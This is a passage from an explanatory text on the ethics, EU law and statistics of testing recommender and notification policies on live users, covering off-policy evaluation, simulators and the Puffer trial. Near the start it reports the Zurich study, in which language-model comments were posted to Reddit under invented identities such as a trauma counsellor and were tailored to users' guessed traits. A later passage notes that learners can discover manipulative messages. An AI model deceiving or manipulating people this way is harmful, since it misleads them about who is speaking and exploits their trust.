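The second case involved deception. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand comments written by language models in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and for some comments a model had guessed the other person's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. The moderators made the experiment public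 in April 2025. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

Both reviews changed little. Cornell's board found that it had no authority over the experiment, and the Zurich committee could not enforce its advice. A review protects users only if the reviewer sees the plan before the test and can reject it.

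Some live experiments on the public cause no such trouble. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes Puffer, a free Stanford website that streams six television channels and randomly assigns each session to one of several algorithms for choosing the picture quality. Anyone could take part, and viewers did not know which algorithm they had. A Stanford review board determined that Puffer was not human subjects research, which requires full ethics review and, usually, informed consent. This seems reasonable, because the trial varied how software compresses video, its records were about picture quality and playback, and the worst likely result was a stalled programme.

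The line is less clear than it looks, though, because the Puffer study also compared how long people kept watching, which is what a feed company wants to increase. A recommender that learned to keep people up until two in the morning would produce the same kind of record. Both Puffer and the news app log how people use a screen, but that isn't enough for Puffer's finding to carry over, because what a system varies matters more than what it records.

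Puffer also shows that people can agree to an experiment without knowing which version they will get, which would answer the objection that consent spoils the comparison. But volunteers may still differ from everyone else. Puffer did not work in Safari or on iPhones, and that alone made its viewers an unusual group. If a news app tested only on readers who had ticked a consent box, the results would probably reflect its most patient readers.

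### Whether an untested change is an experiment too

Companies routinely change their products without asking anyone. If the news app gives a new policy to all 10 million users at once, no one calls it an experiment and no ethics board reviews it, but people object if the app gives the same policy to only 100,000 users and compares the results. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has called this reaction the "A/B illusion". Defenders of platform testing argue that both are experiments on users, and that the full release is worse because it exposes more people and teaches the company less.

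At the worst rate in the news app's plan, a release to everyone would cause 20,000 extra unsubscribes a day and use up the one-week test's whole harm budget in about 100 minutes.

The argument works when the company could reasonably have given either version to everybody. This is true of many A/B tests, and requiring signed consent for each of them would mostly lead to more untested releases. The argument doesn't cover the Zurich comments. Without the study, the forum would not have had an invented trauma counsellor, so the study created the risk that it measured. The Facebook experiment falls in between. The company filtered feeds every day, but it seems unlikely that it was planning to release a feed with fewer of your friends' happy posts.

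Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. In an ordinary A/B test, a person has looked at both versions. A learner that explores tries combinations of message, user and hour that no employee has looked at, and it tries some of them precisely because nobody knows what they do. A company can't claim that it would have released those combinations anyway, only that it set limits on what the learner may try. Its defence is therefore only as good as the list of forbidden actions and the budget. Even where the defenders are right that an untested release is worse, this is just as much a reason to object to untested releases.

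### The law in late 2026

The European Union regulates some of these tests, mainly according to the system's purpose. Its AI Act exempts most testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems on real people outside regulatory sandboxes, the Act's term for supervised programmes. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices.

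The provider must submit a testing plan to the national authority and get it approved. Where national law allows, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Qualified people with the authority to act must oversee it, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions resemble the last entries in the news app's plan, except that an outside authority checks them.

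Article 61 requires participants to consent before the test, after being told its purpose, its expected duration, any inconvenience it may cause them, and their right to refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The provider must document their consent and give them a copy. Police systems are exempt where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm participants.

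Article 60, which sets the rules for real-world testing, has applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*). The requirements for high-risk systems, which these tests are supposed to check, do not apply yet because the standards are late. The amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

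Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques in any AI system, high-risk or not. The ban covers subliminal and purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A false "Someone mentioned you" notification is deceptive, but an unnecessary tap is hardly significant harm. Even for the Zurich comments, a regulator would have to show that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely.

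The Act's ban covers distorting effects that nobody intended, but the technique must be either subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative. A reinforcement learner may find a manipulative message that no person designed, and the wording does not settle whether the company's purpose in running the learner counts. A company that has seen the pattern in its logs and leaves the learner running would have a much weaker excuse.

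Most ordinary A/B tests fall outside Articles 60 and 61. Choosing news notifications, for example, is not on the high-risk list. Even for a listed use, Article 60 covers tests before a system goes on the market or into service, so it doesn't seem to apply to a comparison of two versions already in use. A substantial modification can bring other duties, though. The rules depend more on the product than on the method, so if the same learner chose which job advertisements to show people, it could count as a recruitment system, and a first live test would need an approved plan and everyone's consent. The Act uses "emotion recognition" only for guesses from biometric data such as faces, so a feed that guesses a reader's mood from her clicks doesn't count. Facebook could therefore probably repeat its 2012 experiment without asking for consent under Article 61.

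Facebook, however, would also have to consider Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before deploying functionalities likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) lists both annual reports and reports before the launch of new functionalities among the platforms' duties. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The news app, with 10 million, is far below it.

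A very large platform would probably need such an assessment if it replaced its whole recommender with one that learns from every click, but it would not need one for a new button or a small change to the ranking. Article 34 doesn't specify whether showing a feature to 1% of users already counts as deploying it, and the platform is the first to judge what is critical. Under the July amendments, the Commission's AI Office now also enforces the AI Act's rules for features that use AI.

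Data protection and consumer law still apply to all of these tests, so the news app needs a legal basis for using its readers' data. But neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act requires the app to show anyone its plan before it sends the first message.

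## Judging and training a new policy from logged data

Before a new policy chooses any user's message, the news app's team can use off-policy evaluation to estimate from the log how well the policy would perform, provided the app recorded the necessary data when it made the logged decisions.

Jagerman and colleagues record the situation, action, reward and propensity for every decision. A platform that replaces its policy often should also record the policy version, so that analysts know which policy's probabilities apply to each record. The recorded situation has to be the policy's input at the time of the decision. If the team reconstructs it from the user's account a month later, an entry such as "opened four of the last ten messages" will describe a different set of ten messages.

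Logging the propensity is of little use if it is always 1. If the baseline has never sent science to students, more records from it won't show how students react to science. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019), which describes a recommender trained on YouTube's logs, uses a partial solution. If a fixed rule picked different videos at different times in the same situation, the method treats the rule as having chosen between them at random. This works only if nothing else changed in between. If a rule sent politics in election week and science the week after, the difference in users' reactions mostly reflects the change of week, not the change of topic.

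### Reweighting what users did

Write π_b for the baseline policy and π for the new one. In state s, the new policy's average reward is the probability of each action times the average reward r(s,a) for that action, added up over the actions. Multiplying and dividing by the baseline's probability changes nothing:

Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a) = Σ_a π_b(a|s) · [π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)] · r(s,a)

But the right-hand side is an average over actions chosen by the baseline, and those are the ones in the log. With n records, the estimate is

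V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ|sᵢ)

This method is importance sampling, also called inverse propensity scoring (IPS) when applied to single decisions. For example, a new policy might always send the science message, which the baseline sent with 10% probability. Among 100,000 records, about 10,000 contain a science message. Each of these gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the rest get a weight of 0. If 500 of the 10,000 users opened the message, the new policy's estimated open rate is 500 × 10 / 100,000 = 5%.

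For whole trajectories the weights multiply. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the users' reactions. The reactions follow the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and only the known choice probabilities remain. That cancellation makes the method attractive where no good simulator exists, since nobody has to model the user. With R(τ) for the return of trajectory τ, the estimate from one trajectory is

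V̂(τ) = R(τ) · Π_{t=1..T} π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

Theocharous and colleagues mostly use a version that weights each reward separately. Wednesday's opens can't depend on what the app sends on Friday, so the Friday ratio adds only noise to Wednesday's reward, and the per-step form leaves it out:

V̂(τ) = Σ_{t=1..T} γ^(t−1) r_t · Π_{j=1..t} π(a_j|s_j) / π_b(a_j|s_j)

Both forms are unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as the baseline gives some probability to everything the new policy would do. Estimates from the per-step form vary less from one log to the next.

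Even so, the usable share of a log shrinks quickly as trajectories get longer. Suppose the baseline chooses between two equally likely actions each day for ten days, and the new policy has one fixed choice for each day. A logged trajectory agrees with the new policy on all ten days with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About 98 of 100,000 users match, and each gets a weight of 1,024, so a few keen readers among them could decide the result. The per-step form can use half the users for the first day's reward and a quarter for the second day's, but only about 98 users for the tenth day's.

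Matches are rarer for the news app because it has six options. If the new policy always sends a message that had a 10% propensity in the log, a user's logged actions match it for seven days with probability 10⁻⁷, which is on average one of the app's 10 million users.

Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of by n, keeps extreme weights from inflating the estimate, but it also biases the estimate toward the old policy's value. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) point out in *Bootstrapping with Models* that with a single trajectory the weight cancels, so the result estimates the old policy's value. As trajectories accumulate, it moves toward the new policy's value. When few logged users match the new policy, a bad policy may therefore look about as good as the one in production.

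### Adding a model of the reward

The direct method uses no weights. Analysts fit a model r̂(s,a) that predicts the reward from the situation and the action, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. The estimates are stable, but the model can be wrong, particularly about actions that are rare in the log. Hanna and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such errors in models of how users move from state to state. There may be no data on an action, or the kind of model the analysts chose may be unable to represent the true behaviour, which more data of the same sort won't fix.

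The doubly robust estimator starts from the model and uses the log to correct it. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, gives it in this form:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_a π(a|sᵢ) r̂(sᵢ,a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

Suppose the model predicts that 4% of users will open the science message, but 5% do. The first part of the formula gives 4%. In the 10,000 matching records, opens exceed the prediction by one percentage point on average. These records make up a tenth of the log and each have a weight of ten, so the correction adds 1 point and the estimate is 5%. If the model were right and the propensities wrong, the errors rᵢ − r̂ would average zero whatever their weights, and the estimate would still be 5%. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two to be right.

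When clicks are rare, the gain in precision can be small. Even a perfect model of the open rate can predict only that a given user has a 5% chance of opening the message, not whether that user will open it. In the science example, such a model lowers the variance of the estimate by less than 5%, because nearly all of the noise comes from individual opens. Jeunen notes that the method is not guaranteed to bring improvements in practice. It helps more when the model can explain much of the variation, or when the team is unsure of its propensities.

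Over several days, the model predicts the remaining return, and each day's logged data are used to correct the prediction for that day. Hanna and colleagues combine this with normalised weights. They also cite Thomas and Brunskill, who showed that the model alone can sometimes reach a low error more efficiently than the combination when the weights vary a lot.

### How low the true value could be

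An estimate of 5.3% against a baseline of 5% doesn't justify launching a new policy if its true performance could easily be 4.5%. A lower confidence bound is more useful because it gives a value that the policy's true performance will exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Theocharous and colleagues compare three ways to compute this bound.

A concentration inequality uses only the range and spread of the weighted rewards, so its guarantee holds for any distribution within that range. The t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which becomes roughly true with enough data. The bootstrap creates many new datasets by sampling trajectories from the log with replacement, and computes the estimate for each. For a 95% lower bound, the simplest version takes the 5th percentile of those estimates. Theocharous and colleagues use a refinement that adjusts for lopsided distributions.

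They tested all three on samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from an artificial distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. A 95% bound may fail in 5% of cases. The concentration inequality never failed in 100,000 trials because its bounds were much lower than necessary. The t-test failed less than 5% of the time on small samples and close to 5% on larger ones. The bootstrap's failure rate was around 5% at every sample size. They call the t-test and bootstrap "semi-safe" because each relies on an assumption that can be false. The bootstrap assumes that the log resembles the population, so if the few users who would have hated the new policy are missing from the log, they will be missing from every resample too.

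The concentration inequality that Jagerman and colleagues use is the empirical Bernstein bound. With V for the variance of the weighted rewards wᵢrᵢ, b for the largest value they can take, and 1 − δ for the confidence level, the half-width of the interval is

√(2V ln(2/δ) / (n−1)) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

For the policy that always sends science, b is 10. A weighted reward equals 10 when the baseline sent science and the user opened it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of records, and is 0 otherwise. V is therefore 0.005 × 100 − 0.05², or about 0.4975. With δ = 0.05, the half-widths are:

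| Records | Opens (true rate 5%) | Unsubscribes (true rate 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | ±0.69 points | ±0.17 points |
| 10 million | ±0.06 points | ±0.01 points |

With 100,000 records, the team can't tell a policy with 5.5% opens from the baseline. For unsubscribes, the margin of error is larger than the rate, so the team can't tell from the log whether the policy stays within the 0.12% ceiling. A full day's log of 10 million decisions is enough to settle both questions, though the unsubscribe result covers only unsubscribes on the same day. If the app had sent science to 100,000 people, the margin of error for opens would have been 0.20 points. Measuring this policy from the old policy's log takes roughly ten times as many records as measuring it live.

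The formula also assumes that the records are independent. That is roughly true if ten million records come from ten million people, but not if they come from 100,000 people over 100 days, because each person's habits then affect 100 records.

### Training on the log at YouTube

The same weights can be used to train a policy. Chen and colleagues started from REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Without the weights, REINFORCE favours items that the old policy showed often, because they had more chances to collect reward. In a simple setting, the new policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items with rewards 1 to 10 and an old policy that favoured the worst ones. By their formula, the learner without weights would choose the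 best item less than 5% of the time, while the learner with weights learned to choose it every time.

The correction multiplies each record's contribution to the policy update by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). The exact version would also include the ratios for every other step of the trajectory, but their product has such high variance that Chen and colleagues dropped them and accepted a slight bias. They also had to estimate π_b, because several recommenders supplied videos to YouTube's pages and the team didn't control all of them. To do this, they trained a second output of the policy's neural network to predict which video the mixture of old policies would show.

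YouTube shows many videos at once, whereas the correction above optimises a single choice. Choosing sets of K videos from a catalogue of millions would give the learner an impossible number of actions. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that a user interacts with at most one video on the page, and that a video's return doesn't depend on its neighbours. If the system draws K times from π, video a appears on the page with probability

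α(a|s) = 1 − (1 − π(a|s))^K

Training for a place on the page, rather than for the top spot, multiplies the correction by the derivative of α:

λ_K = K (1 − π(a|s))^(K−1)

With K = 16, a video with a 1% chance per draw has its usual update multiplied by almost 14. At 20% per draw, the video appears on about 97% of pages and the multiplier is 0.56. At 50%, the multiplier is practically zero. The learner therefore stops promoting a video that is already almost sure to appear, which leaves room for the second-best one.

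In live tests, the single-choice correction had no significant effect on watch time, but it raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% and nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most-suggested videos. The top-K version then raised watch time by 0.85%, while views fell by 0.16%. The production system capped the weights at e³, about 20. Raising the cap to e⁵, about 148, reduced watch time by 0.52%. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the policy copying a few logged choices that happened to turn out well.

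These are real gains from logged data on a very large platform, by the platform's own measure. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in views as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more. That is harder to accept, because the next improvement lowered views. The reward covered the following 4 to 10 hours and the tests ran for days, so the results provide little evidence about habits that take months to form. Missing propensities are still a problem on large platforms. In 2026, engineers comparing advertising policies at Meta also had no logged propensities and had to estimate the weights.

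### Distrusting what the log barely covers

A learner can exploit errors in estimates made from logged data, just as it can exploit errors in a simulator. Suppose a morning message about chess went to 200 users and got 14 opens, or 7%, while the usual message went to 50,000 users and got 5%. An ordinary learner would switch everyone to chess, even though 200 users are too few to show that the chess message is better. If the learner plans several days ahead, the error also affects its estimates for earlier days, because it values today's action by assuming it will take the action that looks best tomorrow, which may be chess again.

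Pessimistic learning ranks actions by a cautious estimate, such as the lower end of a 95% interval. By that measure, the chess message scores about 4.0% and the usual message 4.8%, so the learner keeps the usual message. The chess message may still be better, but the team can only find out by sending it to more people, because a fixed log gains no new data.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys the theory behind judging and training policies from logged data. The guarantees depend on coverage, which is how well the log represents the situations the new policy would reach and the actions it would take. Worse coverage raises the number of records needed, and halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it. Where the log lacks coverage entirely, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. Steier recommends that teams measure coverage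 before deciding whether to launch. If coverage is poor, they would report an interval for the policy's value and delay the launch until they have collected more data.

A less formal precaution is to keep the new policy close to the old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Horizon, a platform for training such policies, handles notifications. The first version learns entirely from the old system's logs, and a controller adjusts the sending threshold to keep the number of messages near its previous level. The policy then retrains daily on data from its own traffic. In the A/B test, it starts level with the old system and improves as more of the data become on-policy. The logs were apparently enough to match the old system, and much of the improvement had to come from live users.

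### How the estimates go wrong

Missing support is the easiest failure to detect if the team checks the importance weights. When the log covers everything the new policy does, the weights average 1. Suppose the baseline never sends science to students, who make up 20% of users, and the new policy sends it to everyone. The students' records all get weight 0, so the average weight drops to 0.8. If everybody opens science 5% of the time, importance sampling returns 4%. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 5%, but this assumes that students behave like everyone else. The direct method also returns a plausible estimate for students, but the team can't tell from the estimate that the model had no records of students receiving science.

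*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising at Meta, bounds the direct method's error by three terms: the model's error where the log has good coverage, the share μ of the new policy's choices that the log barely covers, and a sampling error. More records can shrink the sampling error and improve the model, but they don't reduce μ. The study proposes trusting the offline winner if 2μ is below the loss the team can accept, and running an A/B test otherwise. Taken literally, this rule would send nearly every candidate to a live test, because the bound allows for users clicking on every barely covered advertisement or on none. In the study's simulations, μ averaged 12% even with good overlap, which permits a loss of 24 percentage points, yet the better estimators lost almost nothing.

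The average weight can also reveal wrong propensities. Suppose a rule applied after the policy replaces some repeated politics messages with science. Users then receive science 20% of the time, but the log still records 10%. The estimate for always sending science doubles to 10%, and the average weight is 2 instead of 1. Smaller errors may cancel between groups, so it makes sense to check the average for each action and each large group of users. At Meta, caching and audience targeting alter what the ranking model selected, and nobody logs the resulting probabilities. Malmir and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier, a program trained to tell which policy would have produced a given advertisement for a given user, so the accuracy of the weights depends on the classifier.

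Checks on the weights can't detect whether users have changed. Theocharous and colleagues mention trends and seasons, which can make a log from March misleading about June. A team can test for this by using an old log to estimate the performance of a policy that later ran live, then comparing the estimate with the actual results. *Taming the Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Deffayet, 2024) adds that recommendations, which the platform controls, can also change users by boring them or altering how they see the world.

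This is a problem in the science example, because a science message in the log usually follows several days of other subjects, while under the new policy it would follow nine science messages in a row. Evaluating one decision at a time therefore gives the open rate for an occasional science message and misses any boredom caused by repetition. Weighting whole trajectories would capture that boredom in principle, but almost nobody in the log got science for ten days running, so the log can't easily be used to tell whether people would tire of it.

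A new policy that fills ten places in order from 1,000 articles has about 10³⁰ possible actions, so the exact page it chooses will hardly ever occur in the log. Analysts therefore have to assume something about how users read a page. Chen and colleagues assumed that videos don't affect each other, which is wrong when five of them show the same goal. Each video looks attractive by itself, so the estimate adds up the clicks expected for all five, but the user watches only one. A sign of this failure is that a page's live result falls well short of the sum predicted for its items, especially when the items are alike.

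Finally, a team can overestimate a policy by testing many candidates on one log and reporting the winner's score. Suppose fifty policies, each as different from the baseline as always sending science, all have a true open rate of 5%. With 100,000 records, the standard error of each estimate is 0.22 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the fifty would score about 5.5% on average by luck alone. Widening the intervals so that all fifty hold at once raises the half-width from 0.69 to 1.05 points. An easier remedy is to choose the winner on one part of the log and score it on another. A drop in the winner's score on the second part is a sign of the problem. Theocharous and colleagues split their users into three separate sets, for training, for choosing among versions during training, and for the final estimate.

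### How well the estimates have matched live tests

Malmir and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison of offline estimation methods. Six policies, the production one and five candidates, each served a separate share of live traffic, so their actual click rates were known. They then repeated the offline estimates on 50 random subsamples and counted how often each method picked the best candidate. Random guessing would pick it 20% of the time.

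| Method | Picked the best candidate | Average error in the click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, estimated weights | 24% | 4.1% |
| Direct method | 36% | 14.1% |
| Direct method, model trained for the candidates | 40% | 11.6% |
| Doubly robust | 38% | 1.9% |
| Doubly robust, model trained for the candidates | 44% | 2.0% |

The errors are relative, so a 2% error on a 5% click rate would be 0.1 percentage points. The direct method's value estimates were far off, but it picked winners better than importance sampling did. This can happen because an error shared by all candidates doesn't change their order. A team that must stay within a fixed limit needs accurate values, and the doubly robust estimates were by far the most accurate here. None of the methods reliably chose between the candidates, which were almost tied. The method in the table's third row reversed its top two in 24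 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates should be compared in an A/B test.

The percentages deserve some caution because the 50 subsamples all come from the same six policies and the researchers were testing their own method. In their simulator, where candidates differed more, the best doubly robust version identified the best policy in 90% of trials with poor overlap and 99% with good overlap. The gap between those figures and 44% suggests that logs can distinguish clearly different policies but cannot detect the small improvements a mature platform usually tests.

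A narrow confidence interval does not mean an estimate is accurate. Lee and colleagues checked several estimators on public click logs from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop. The tested policy had also run live there, so its true click rate was known to be 0.420%. The direct method's 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, was narrow but missed this value. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator gave intervals about twenty times wider, which contained it. On Thumbtack's notifications, a carelessly computed bootstrap interval could make every candidate policy look significantly better than the one in use, but with correct intervals none did.

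Thumbtack later ran a live test with the reward that this analysis had favoured. As predicted, the old one-day reward would have promoted messages that did poorly over 25 days, although the researchers say this ranking had low statistical power. The test's main business measure didn't change, which they attribute to the messages being too similar to make a difference for the users who produce most conversions. Better evaluation helped the company avoid a misleading reward, but it couldn't add a good message to the five available.

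*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025) reports mixed results from a system that chooses the layout of advertising banners. For one new method, importance sampling predicted an improvement of more than 1%, and live tests found 0.5 to 1%, so the prediction was in the right direction but a little too high. For policies trained directly on importance weights, live performance did not match the predictions. A policy trained to score well on an estimate also exploits the estimate's errors, which may explain the mismatch.

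Jeunen got more encouraging results by combining several estimators computed from the same log, accounting for correlations between their errors. On a ZOZOTOWN campaign, the combined interval was less than half as wide as the doubly robust estimator's and still contained the true value. This is a good result on accuracy, but the data allow a comparison for only one new policy at a time, so they can't show whether the method would choose correctly between policies that perform similarly.

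Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, argues that offline evaluation can sometimes pick the wrong winner less often than an A/B test, although its individual estimates are less accurate. Two candidates scored on the same log are affected by the same chance variation, which partly cancels when the team compares them, whereas an A/B test gives each candidate different users. Both this paper and *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) use such ideas to get more information from live tests.

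Some platforms look instead for a simple offline score that tends to move with live results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used a live experiment at the German shop OTTO to find scores that tracked clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. Such a score doesn't require propensities, but it is not guaranteed to track live results outside the range of policies the experiment covered, so a team would have to check it again after a large change.

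A team can also fill gaps in the log with generated trajectories. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds synthetic trajectories to a real log and uses the real ones to correct the resulting bias, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects its reward model. In tests on inventory, robotics and medical problems, the method's intervals contained the true values at the intended rate. The paper does not test the method on a digital platform, where the generator would have to produce realistic user behavior.

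## Building a simulator from records and checking it

A log records how users responded to the old policy. To estimate how they would respond to a new one, analysts can fit a user model to the log and run the new policy on simulated users. The model must specify each user's starting state, how the user responds to the system's actions, and how the user's state then changes.

### The parts of a simulated user

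RecSim, an open-source toolkit from Google, builds a simulator from separate parts so that researchers can change one at a time. In the version Ie, Hsu and colleagues describe in *RECSIM* (2019), a user model samples a simulated user with interests, a level of satisfaction and a time budget. Some of these traits are hidden from the recommender. A choice model gives the probability of each response to a recommendation. A transition model then updates the user, for example by reducing the time budget or shifting the user's interests.

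Write z for the user's full state, including the hidden part, h for what the policy can see, a for the action and y for the response. In simplified form, the probability of one simulated history is

p(z₀) · Π_{t=1..T} π(a_t | h_t) · p(y_t | z_{t−1}, a_t) · p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_t, y_t)

To test another policy, a team replaces π and keeps the other factors.

Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the logged histories most probable. Because nobody recorded the hidden part of z, different explanations can fit equally well. Suppose the news app's open rate falls from 6% to 4% after five days of messages in a row. Perhaps every reader is slightly bored and will recover after a day without a message. Or perhaps a third of readers have stopped opening messages for good, which would also reduce the rate from 6% to 4%. If a policy gives readers a day off, the first model predicts that the rate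 will return to 6%, and the second predicts that it will stay at 4%. We can use the log to tell which model is right only if some readers had days off, as they do in the news app.

RecSim's example users are hand-written, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote them. In one example, users have hidden interests that the recommender can discover only by trying topics. When interest in the topic mattered more to these users than the item's quality, a method that deliberately tried topics it knew little about got clicks on 25.2% of its recommendations, while a method that always chose the best item for the average user got 17.6%. When interest and quality mattered about equally, the figures were 9.8% and 9.6%. A team that wrote the second kind of user into its simulator would conclude that exploration barely helps, and running the simulator longer wouldn't correct the assumption.

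Ie and colleagues accept this limit and write that they "do not expect policies learned in simulation to be deployed in live systems". They offer RecSim for comparing algorithms under known assumptions.

*RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar approach to simulating online advertising. In its example, a person looks at products 104, 52 and 71 in a shop and leaves for another website. There she ignores an advertisement for product 42, then clicks one for product 52 and returns to the shop. An adjustable noise level sets how closely clicks on advertisements follow browsing. Browsing records alone are enough to rank the advertisements correctly when there is no noise, but with a lot of noise the recommender has to learn from advertisements it has already shown.

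Rohde and colleagues built the simulator because reweighting logged data works badly for policies very different from the old one. A simulator gives a stable estimate for such policies, but the estimate depends on assumptions about users and can be stable even if those assumptions are wrong.

Google later fitted simulated users to real records, using a successor called RecSim NG. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues describe this work on the YouTube Music sign-up page in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024). New users scroll through a list of artists, select the ones they like and stop whenever they want, while a policy decides which artists to show next. Testing a bad policy here is risky because each person signs up only once.

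The hidden state is the person's taste in music, which the researchers estimated from what people listened to in the weeks after signing up. This estimate is imperfect because what people select at sign-up also affects what the service plays them later. One neural network learned to generate plausible sets of favourite artists for a given country and device. A second learned from sign-up sessions to predict whether a person with those favourites would select or skip each artist, and whether they would continue. The simulated users signed up through YouTube Music's production software, so the team had to model only the person. The software kept the simulated users' data separate from everyone else's.

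### How the old policy gets into the simulator

A log also reflects what the old policy showed, and to whom. Suppose the news app sends a football message to half of 100,000 football fans and to 10% of 100,000 other readers. Of those who receive it, 10% of the fans and 2% of the others open it. The log then contains 5,200 opens from 60,000 messages, or 8.7%, although only 6% would open the message if it went to all 200,000 readers. If the simulator applies the logged rate to every reader, it overestimates how often readers open football messages, and a policy trained in it will send too many of them.

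Analysts can correct this with the same weighting used in importance sampling. The fans' 5,000 opens then count double and the others' 200 count ten times, which gives 12,000 opens from 200,000 readers, or 6%. A simulator that distinguished fans from other readers would also give the right answer, but the log doesn't always contain the trait that matters.

Ratings are hard to build a simulator from because people choose what to rate, and they tend to choose things they like. In *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues report that 24.6% of ordinary ratings in a Yahoo dataset gave the top mark of 5, compared with only 2.6% when 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen items.

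Their simulator, SOFA, predicts a rating for every user and item, and a simulated user clicks if the prediction is above 3. To fit the predictions ŷ to the logged ratings y, they minimise

(1/NM) Σ_{(u,i) in the log} δ(y_ui, ŷ_ui) / p_ui

N is the number of users and M is the number of items. The function δ measures the error, for example as a squared difference, and p_ui is the probability that user u's rating of item i is in the log. If those probabilities are correct, then on average the sum equals the error over all ratings, including the missing ones. In practice, analysts have to estimate the probabilities.

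On the Yahoo data, the corrected simulator predicted clicks and skips with 89% accuracy, against 76% without the correction. On a second dataset, both versions reached 83%. Policies collected more clicks during training in the uncorrected simulator because its simulated users clicked too readily. But when Huang and colleagues tested the finished policies in a simulator based on the randomly chosen items, those trained in SOFA did better in most comparisons. A team that chose the simulator with the higher training scores would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

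The correction can also do harm. In artificial data with little bias, policies from SOFA did worse over ten recommendations, probably because large weights on a few low ratings made the simulated users too negative. These policies were tested only in another simulator, not on real users. A platform that makes some recommendations at random could run the same comparison on its own records.

### The Puffer trial

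Streaming video is a much harder test, because researchers have tried policies trained in simulation on real viewers. Puffer, the Stanford television website, cuts its video into pieces of about two seconds and prepares ten versions of each, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. An algorithm picks which version to send. Better versions are usually larger and take longer to arrive. The viewer's browser stores up to 15 seconds of upcoming video in a buffer, and the picture freezes if the buffer runs empty.

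The simplest algorithm in the trial, a buffer rule called BBA, allows larger pieces when the buffer is fuller. MPC-HM estimates the connection's speed from the last five pieces and plans several pieces ahead, and RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious version of it. Pensieve is a neural network that its developers trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded network speeds. The reward used in training rises with bitrate and falls with stalls and changes in bitrate. In its developers' own tests, Pensieve had outperformed the other three.

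Yan and colleagues compared these four with their own algorithm, Fugu, in a blinded randomised trial over about eight months of 2019. The primary analysis covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing. The quality scores measure how closely the picture matches the uncompressed original.

| Algorithm | Picture quality (dB) | Time stalled (%) | Average minutes on site | Variation in quality (dB) |
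|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBA (buffer rule) | 16.56 | 0.19 | 32.1 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 16.26 | 0.17 | 31.6 | 1.05 |
| MPC-HM | 16.61 | 0.22 | 30.8 | 0.79 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 16.01 | 0.12 | 31.0 | 0.98 |
| Fugu | 16.64 | 0.13 | 33.6 | 0.74 |

Pensieve did not outperform the simpler buffer rule overall. It stalled less and its picture was steadier, but its picture quality was lower. The difference in stalling was also within the margin of error, which was 13% to 21% of each stall figure. Only 4% of streams stalled at all, so stalls are hard to measure precisely even in a large trial.

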